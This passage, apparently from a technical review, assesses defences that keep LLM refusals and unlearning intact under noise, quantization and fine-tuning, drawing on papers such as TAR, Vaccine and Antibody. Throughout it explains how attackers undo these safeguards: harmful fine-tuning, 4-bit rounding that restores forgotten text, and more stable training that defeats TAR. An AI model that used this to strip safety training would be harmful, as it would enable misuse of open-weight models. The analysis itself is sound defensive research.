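They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on safety data for 100 ordinary steps, then for ten zeroth-order steps with eight random samples each. In a second version, they measured which layers raised the safety loss most when perturbed with noise or quantized, and refined only four of those. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench requests, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

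| Damage | Released model | After 100 ordinary steps | Plus 10 zeroth-order steps, all layers | Plus 10 zeroth-order steps, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |

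The 100 ordinary steps produced most of the improvement. They more than halved the ASR after 4-bit rounding of the weights, although their optimizer doesn't seek flatness. The zeroth-order steps added at most 2.4 points of improvement in the table. Under weight noise, the kind of damage their random steps most resemble, the all-layer version made no difference according to any of the three graders.

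Ten such steps are unlikely to do much. Eight random directions in a space of 8 billion dimensions contain, on average, about one part in a billion of the gradient's squared length. The all-layer version barely changed the undamaged model, whose perplexity went from 9.4069 to 9.4067.

Chance could explain the gains after quantization. Liu and colleagues also chose layers with two standard pruning scores, which estimate how important each weight is to a network. Before any damage, the two resulting models and the one with the four sensitive layers had the same ASR of 7.0% and almost identical perplexity. After 4-bit rounding, their ASRs were 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7%. If nearly identical models can differ by almost five points, a drop from 9.0% to 6.7% is weak evidence of greater robustness.

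The researchers checked whether ten more ordinary steps would work as well. Across noise and quantization, the average attack success rate was lower when the last ten of 110 steps were zeroth-order than when all 110 were ordinary. This rules out the number of steps as the explanation, but not random variation between similar models. Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with small improvements under rounding and stronger activation noise and almost none under weight noise.

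The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. It proves that one zeroth-order step with a small enough learning rate reduces the average gap between the noisy loss and the ordinary loss. The proof assumes that the model's ordinary gradient is exactly zero before the step, which 100 steps of training are unlikely to achieve. Liu and colleagues didn't measure curvature before and after the extra steps, so their results don't show whether the safety loss became flatter.

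The extra steps took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the ordinary safety training, and needed about a third of its peak memory. They did not change accuracy on general benchmarks, whereas the ordinary training lowered it from 67.8% to 66.5% and raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4.

### Flattening the new task

Fine-tuning on benign data normally removes refusals. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained models on Alpaca with ASAM, a flatness-seeking optimizer, and compared the results with standard fine-tuning and with LoRA's low-rank updates. The table covers the models trained on 10,000 extra safety examples. Before the Alpaca fine-tuning, these models had an ASR of 0% and MMLU scores of 63.1% for Llama and 73.7% for Qwen.

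| Model and number of Alpaca examples | ASR, standard | ASR, ASAM | ASR, LoRA | MMLU, standard | MMLU, ASAM | MMLU, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.2% | 53.2% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 68.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% | 48.5% | 62.8% | 70.5% |

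ASAM preserved a substantial share of refusals in both models without using any safety data. Guo and colleagues conclude that its protection weakens with more fine-tuning, but this is true only for Qwen, where the gain over standard fine-tuning fell from 43 points to 23. In Llama, the gain stayed at about 18 points. Protection also depended on the starting model. In the released version of Qwen, which lacked the extra safety training, ASAM roughly halved the ASR after 100 examples but gave no protection after 5,000.

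The researchers attribute the benefit to lower sharpness in the late layers, but they report curvature only for standard fine-tuning. They also don't report how far the weights moved or how well each model learned to follow Alpaca's instructions. A method that learned less from Alpaca would preserve both refusals and exam scores, which is the pattern in the table.

The training settings don't settle the question. ASAM used the same learning rate as standard fine-tuning but half the batch size, so it made 50 updates instead of 25 on 100 examples. More updates would normally move the weights farther, so smaller movement is a less obvious explanation. But the paper describes the ASAM perturbation as "applied at the beginning". If this means only the first few updates, ASAM may have worked partly like the learning-rate warm-up that preserved refusals in Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiments.

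There is also a gap in the reasoning. ASAM flattened the loss on Alpaca, not the loss on refusals, so it isn't obvious why refusals should benefit. Springer and colleagues' theory of curvature coupling offers one possible link. In the two-weight example used to explain that theory, the new task starts to push the safety weight s only after the other weight, f, has risen. SAM measures the gradient slightly uphill, where f is smaller by ρ. This weakens the push, and after time t the safety weight has moved by

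0.05t² − 0.1ρt

instead of 0.05t². With ρ = 0.05, the damage to refusals is 19% lower at t = 1 but only 5% lower at t = 4.

This kind of protection would fade as training continues, as it did in Qwen but not in the Llama model. It would also work only against coupling. If the new task pushed s equally hard from the first step, SAM would make no difference in this example. Measuring the coupling during standard and ASAM fine-tuning would show whether real models behave this way.

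LoRA did much better than ASAM in every row, although it doesn't seek flat regions. Limiting which changes are possible may therefore protect refusals more than flattening the loss does. However, LoRA also had its own learning rate and batch size and made only 20 updates on 100 examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting changes. LoRA sometimes did slightly more damage than full fine-tuning in Springer and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't reliably protective.

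ASAM also roughly doubles the computation, while LoRA saves memory. Both preserved general knowledge better than standard fine-tuning did, so protecting refusals with either method didn't require lower exam scores.

### Adding safety data to the search

*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts SAM's two-stage update to protect refusals more directly. The method starts with 50 harmful requests, each with a safe answer and a harmful one, and computes the direction in weight space that makes the harmful answers more likely relative to the safe ones. It then compares the new task's loss at the current weights with its loss a short way along this direction. If the loss is lower there, ordinary training is likely to drift toward harmful behaviour.

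Next, safety-aware probing searches for a small change to the activations in layers 11 to 20 that makes moving in the harmful direction less useful for the new task. It computes the task's gradient with this change in place, updates the weights, and removes the activation change. SAM, by contrast, searches for the weight change that most raises the training loss.

Safety-aware probing reduced harmful answers in a test on three 7-billion-weight models, each fine-tuned on 2,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA. A moderation model judged their answers to 1,000 harmful requests. On average, 32.5% of answers were harmful before fine-tuning, 37.4% after standard fine-tuning and 23.1% after fine-tuning with safety-aware probing. With probing, the models learned the new task just as well, scoring 0.519 for similarity to the reference answers compared with 0.516 for standard fine-tuning, so learning less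 can't explain the improvement.

Flatness doesn't explain much of the safety improvement. The models ended up safer than they started, so the method must have used the safety examples to improve their safety rather than only preserve it. Lisa, a method that adds safety data to fine-tuning, reached 25.9%, though with a lower task score of 0.501. Wu and colleagues tracked how the task loss changed along the harmful direction, which mainly measures slope rather than curvature. A fairer test of flatness would give ordinary SAM the same safety examples.

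The method also takes much more compute per update than standard fine-tuning, even with small safety batches, because each update involves five gradient calculations: two for the safety examples, two for the activation change and one for the weights.

The study's most useful evidence about geometry is the comparison that motivated it. While fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, Wu and colleagues compared the direction that improved the new task with the direction that favoured harmful answers. The cosine similarity between them was above 0.3 in many layers. Nadaf's comparable figure for chat data was 0.023, though with a different model and a different definition of harm.

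If 0.3 is typical, benign fine-tuning directly reduces safety from the first step, and curvature coupling isn't needed to explain the damage. A flatter refusal loss would still reduce the harm from each step. But flattening only the new task's loss, as ASAM does, would leave most of that direct effect in place.

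## Do flatter solutions withstand deliberate attempts to undo them?

Noise, quantization and benign fine-tuning usually do limited damage, and they don't target a model's refusals. An attacker who has the weights can choose which direction to move them and what data to train on, and can keep training if the model still refuses.

Suppose refusals fail once their loss has risen by 0.5. If the curvature in the worst direction is 100, this happens when the weights move 0.1 in that direction. Lowering the curvature to 25 doubles the distance to 0.2, which may be enough for refusals to survive an accidental change of fixed size. But an attacker who moves the weights 0.01 in that direction with each step can still make refusals fail by taking 20 steps instead of 10.

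Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge, such as hazardous biology or the text of a copyrighted book. Relearning is later training that brings the knowledge back. Unlearning and teaching refusals are both meant to suppress something the model learned in pretraining, though they aren't the same.

### Unlearning at the worst nearby point

An unlearning method usually minimizes a forget loss, which is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted material, plus a retain loss, which is low when the model keeps its other abilities. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to the first of these. They choose the weights θ that minimize

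max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_forget(θ + δ) + λ ℓ_retain(θ)

where δ stands for the attacker's change to the weights, ρ limits its length, and λ sets the importance of the retained abilities.

The radius used in training, ρ = 0.01, is tiny next to the distance of about 1.7 that a single AdamW step can cover in a 7-billion-weight model. Unlearning worked less well at ρ = 0.1, so a larger radius isn't a simple solution. Any protection against a realistic attack has to come from flatness well beyond the training radius.

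Their main test used Zephyr-7B-beta and the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice exam used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The basic method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the text to be forgotten as examples of bad answers. They combined it with SAM and four other ways of smoothing the loss. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions and, in the last column, on the general MMLU exam. On the hazardous questions, guessing scores 25%, and lower scores are safer.

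| Method | Before relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO with random weight noise | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| NPO with a curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% | 43% |
| NPO with a slope penalty | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 45% |
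| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% | 46% |

With 20 relearning examples, SAM prevented 13 of the 17 points of damage, but with 60 it prevented only 8 of 37. We'd expect this if flatness mostly delays failure.

The number of distinct examples also matters. The SAM model reached 41% after three passes over 20 examples and 55% after one pass over 60, although both process the same number of examples. The ordinary NPO model returned to 63% in both cases. New examples evidently push the weights in harmful directions that repeated ones don't.

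Comparing the smoothing methods gives some evidence that curvature matters as well as slope. For small ρ, SAM mainly reduces slope, as the slope penalty does. But over three passes, the slope penalty gave much less protection than SAM, and the curvature penalty fell in between. However, the strengths of the two penalties may not be comparable, and they were equally effective with 60 examples.

A simpler explanation is that SAM unlearned more thoroughly. All six models started near the guessing level, where accuracy doesn't measure how strongly a model suppresses the right answers. SAM's gradient comes from a point where the forget loss is higher, so it may suppress them more strongly. Under adversarial prompts, the first few words of the SAM model's answers also differed more from the original model's than the NPO model's did. Fan and colleagues connect this to shallow safety training. Their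 plots do show a flatter loss around the SAM model, but along random directions rather than the directions that relearning takes.

SAM also helped two other unlearning methods and slowed relearning of news articles and *Harry Potter* text. The benefit held when the later training data were unrelated to the forgotten material, a situation closer to accidental damage.

In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a similar objective to stop image-reading models from describing objects that aren't there. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, standard unlearning lowered the share of captions that described absent objects from 49.4% to 41.8%, but relearning on 140 examples raised it to 48.9%. With the SAM-like objective, the share was 34.4% before relearning and 34.6% after. mPLUG-Owl-7B was less stable. Even with the SAM-like objective, relearning raised its share from 37.3% to 45.8%,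 about half the increase after standard unlearning.

### Rounding can bring back forgotten text

An attacker may be able to reverse unlearning without training the model further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that storing an unlearned model at lower precision can restore much of the knowledge it had lost. Among unlearning methods that also try to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

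The table gives results for the *Harry Potter* books, scored by how closely the model continues a passage in the book's own words. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, and both unlearning methods include a term that keeps the model's other answers close to the original model's.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
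| After gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| After NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

A model never trained on the books scored 13.6 at 4 bits, so quantization alone doesn't create this ability. The text must still have been recoverable from the unlearned weights.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the result by how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less to avoid side effects, so most weights round to the same values as before unlearning. The rounded NPO model also regained related knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident, with its score rising from 35.1 to 50.4. The original model scored 50.5 after rounding, so the unlearned model seems to have returned close to its old behaviour.

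Their argument is incomplete, however. They state that a weight change must exceed a whole grid step to survive rounding, but the earlier example showed that smaller changes survive on average. Sharpness could complete the explanation if unlearning holds only in a narrow region of weight space and rounding error moves the model out of it. Adding random noise the size of the rounding error to the unlearned weights would test this. If the text came back, the failure wouldn't require the weights to return to their old rounded values.

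AWQ and GPTQ restored about as much forgotten news as plain rounding did. The choice of quantization method mattered more for refusals, where Kadadekar found large losses with AWQ and GPTQ but small ones with another 4-bit format.

As a remedy, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a larger learning rate and updated only the parts of the model with the largest forget gradients. After 4-bit rounding, the NPO model then scored 16.1 on the book text instead of 70.9. But with one unlearning method, the remedy reduced scores for factual knowledge and truthfulness to almost zero. A larger learning rate also moves the weights farther and makes it harder for them to settle in a narrow valley, so either effect could explain why the remedy worked.

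### A less precise optimizer can unlearn more durably

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the unlearning objective fixed and changed the optimizer. They compared Sophia, which estimates curvature, with Adam, which uses gradients, and with versions of Adam that compress the gradient information to 8 bits or 1 bit. Before quantization, all four unlearned about equally well. After 4-bit quantization, Sophia's unlearning was the least robust, Adam's was the second least, and 1-bit Adam's was much more robust.

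Lang and colleagues attribute this to noisier optimizers settling in regions that are harder to disturb. Here too, an alternative explanation is the distance the weights move. A 1-bit optimizer moves every weight by the full learning rate at each step, whereas Adam moves a weight less when its recent gradients partly cancel out. With the same learning rate and number of steps, the 1-bit optimizer could therefore move the weights farther from their old rounded values.

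Zeroth-order optimization was less precise at unlearning but more robust to both quantization and relearning. Lang and colleagues combine it with ordinary gradients to get some of the precision and some of the robustness. Rounding weights back to their old values can't explain the resistance to relearning, so that resistance is better evidence for flatness than the resistance to quantization.

### Simulating the attack during safety training

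Several defences apply the same idea to refusals. They assume that a company fine-tunes its model on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) observed that such training shifts the model's hidden activations on safety examples, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. Their method finds the small changes to each layer's activations that most raise the safety loss, then trains the model to refuse despite them.

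Vaccine trains a model to withstand disturbances to its layers' outputs. This is related to flatness in weight space because a weight change ΔW alters a layer's output for input x by ΔW·x. But Vaccine can apply a different disturbance to each example, while a real weight change affects all examples at once. Vaccine lowered the harmful score, the share of answers that a moderation model flags as harmful, by up to 9.8 points compared with standard safety training.

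Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, perturb the weights instead. They first fine-tune a trial model on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful data and record which safety examples it stops refusing. These "vulnerable" examples are largely the same across tasks and amounts of harmful data, and their loss is more sensitive to weight changes. So sharpness can differ considerably between refusals in the same model.

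The method then trains on whichever group is doing worse, using a mixture of that group's ordinary loss and its loss after a SAM-like uphill step. In a test with sentiment classification and 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 32.9% after standard safety training, 26.4% without the grouping, and 20.0% with the full method, so about half of the improvement came from the grouping.

The full method's advantage stayed at about 13 points after one, three and five passes over the data, although five passes over 1,000 examples is a short attack. With no harmful data, the method lowered the score from 23.1% to 12.4%, so it also helped against accidental damage.

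Antibody, from Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, targets the loss on harmful answers instead of the loss on refusals. During safety training, it penalizes

L_harm(θ) − min over ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ of L_harm(φ)

which is how much a short move could lower the harmful loss. Nguyen and colleagues call a low value flatness. To first order, though, it is ρ times the length of the gradient, so the penalty mostly reduces slope. The second-order term even slightly favours upward curvature along the attacker's path, because the harmful loss then stops falling sooner.

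The penalty is one part of Antibody. In a test with school mathematics and 20% harmful data, the penalty alone lowered the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Giving less weight to suspicious examples during fine-tuning lowered it to 4.4%, and extra training on refusals lowered it to 1.2%. The weighting works only if the company controls the fine-tuning, so it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

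A small harmful gradient also protects the model most when harmful examples are a minority of the dataset, because the benign examples then dominate each update. AdamW rescales small gradients, so an attacker who used only harmful examples would still get full-sized updates. Nguyen and colleagues tested harmful shares of up to 25%.

### The same defence gets different scores

Both papers tested 7-billion-weight Llama models on the same four tasks, with some of the same defences. The table gives the average harmful score. Booster is an earlier method whose update has the same form as Antibody's penalty, but with a fixed strength.

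| Safety training | Chen, Han and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.5% | 33.6% |
| Vaccine | 31.3% | 40.9% |
| Booster | 34.8% | 19.0% |
| Vulnerability-Aware Alignment | 24.8% | Not tested |
| Antibody | Not tested | 7.0% |

Two papers got conflicting results for the defences Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine helped slightly in one paper and made safety worse in the other, while Booster didn't help in one but was effective in the other. Chen, Han and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on data that was 10% harmful. Nguyen and colleagues trained low-rank updates (LoRA) on data that was 20% harmful, and made more passes over it. We can't tell which of these differences mattered, but a defence's score is clearly hard to interpret without the fine-tuning settings.

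The length of the attack matters too. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Panacea* that Vaccine only slowed the rise in harmfulness as fine-tuning continued, as did RepNoise, a defence that pushes activations on harmful content toward random noise. They also found that adding random noise to models after harmful fine-tuning reduced both harmfulness and performance on the new task. Harmful behaviour taught late in training can apparently be fragile as well, though some of the drop in harmfulness may come from broken answers.

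Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested RepNoise and a second defence, TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates attacks during training and is meant to keep hazardous knowledge suppressed afterward. That paper tested TAR against 28 variations of fine-tuning and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

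The re-test repeated some of the original attacks five times, shuffling the training data differently each time. For RepNoise, at two of the learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the same attack on an undefended model. For TAR, the worst run in each of three tests raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions above 60%, close to the level before unlearning. The original results fell within the range of the new runs, so they were reproducible but didn't show the full range of outcomes.

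Other details changed the results as well:

- Standard training software broke both defences more consistently than the original researchers' own code did.
- An early version of TAR scored 25% on the hazardous questions in the usual format but over 45% in a chat format, so it had never fully lost the knowledge.
- Training on unrelated data restored much of the suppressed ability in both defended models.

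TAR also made the model much worse in other ways. The later version's score on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. A model that answers many ordinary questions with nonsense may look resistant to an attack only because it has become hard to train.

Averages can hide these failures. Suppose 26 of 28 attacks leave accuracy at 30% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 32.5%, so the defense looks successful, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. In TAR's original evaluation, the most effective kind of attack made up two of the 28 settings. The flatness results above may hide similar failures, since Fan and colleagues average over five trials and Nguyen and colleagues mostly over three.

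Newer evaluations try to standardize the tests. *TamperBench* (2026) covers 21 open models and nine attacks. It notes that defence papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. *TamperTest* measures safety throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which should help distinguish defences that delay failure from those that limit the damage. Both still rely largely on fine-tuning. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, defences designed to survive fine-tuning failed against simpler attacks, with attack success rates rising from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

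### Flat refusals or a steep harmful loss?

A developer could try to make the refusal loss flat, so that weight changes do little damage, or make the harmful loss so steep that an attacker's training becomes unstable. TAR seems to work at least partly in the second way. Qi, Wei and colleagues found extremely large gradients in the first few steps of some attacks, followed by a spike in the loss. When they made the start of training more stable, the spike largely disappeared and the attack succeeded consistently.

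Steepness is generally a weak defence, because an attacker can avoid the instability it causes by taking smaller training steps. It may still stop someone who uses default training settings.

A confident refusal can look flat without being hard to remove. In the one-decision model used earlier, with refusal probability p and margin slope s, the refusal loss has a slope of (1 − p)s and the loss on harmful answers has a slope of ps. At p = 0.99, these slopes are 0.01s and 0.99s, so the refusal loss is almost flat, but an attacker training on harmful answers gets nearly the largest possible gradient.

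A larger margin or a lower s slows the attacker. Suppose each step moves the weights by 0.01 in the most damaging direction.

| Refusal probability | Margin | s | Steps until the refusal flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 10 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 10 | 69 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 5 | 92 |

Lowering s flattens both the refusal loss and the harmful loss, so it serves the aims of both Vulnerability-Aware Alignment and Antibody. Low s is therefore a better target than a steep harmful loss. Measuring s directly would also show whether a defence had changed the model's sensitivity or only its confidence. But s has to stay low in every direction the attacker might use, and Wei, Huang and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests that fine-tuning can find new routes around a protected part of the model.

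A delay's usefulness depends on who controls the training. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can limit the number of steps and test the result before releasing it, so doubling the time to failure could be useful. For public weights, the attacker's cost is the number of steps times the price per step. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on a fairly small model cost about $200. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of whether the number of steps needed also grows with model size.
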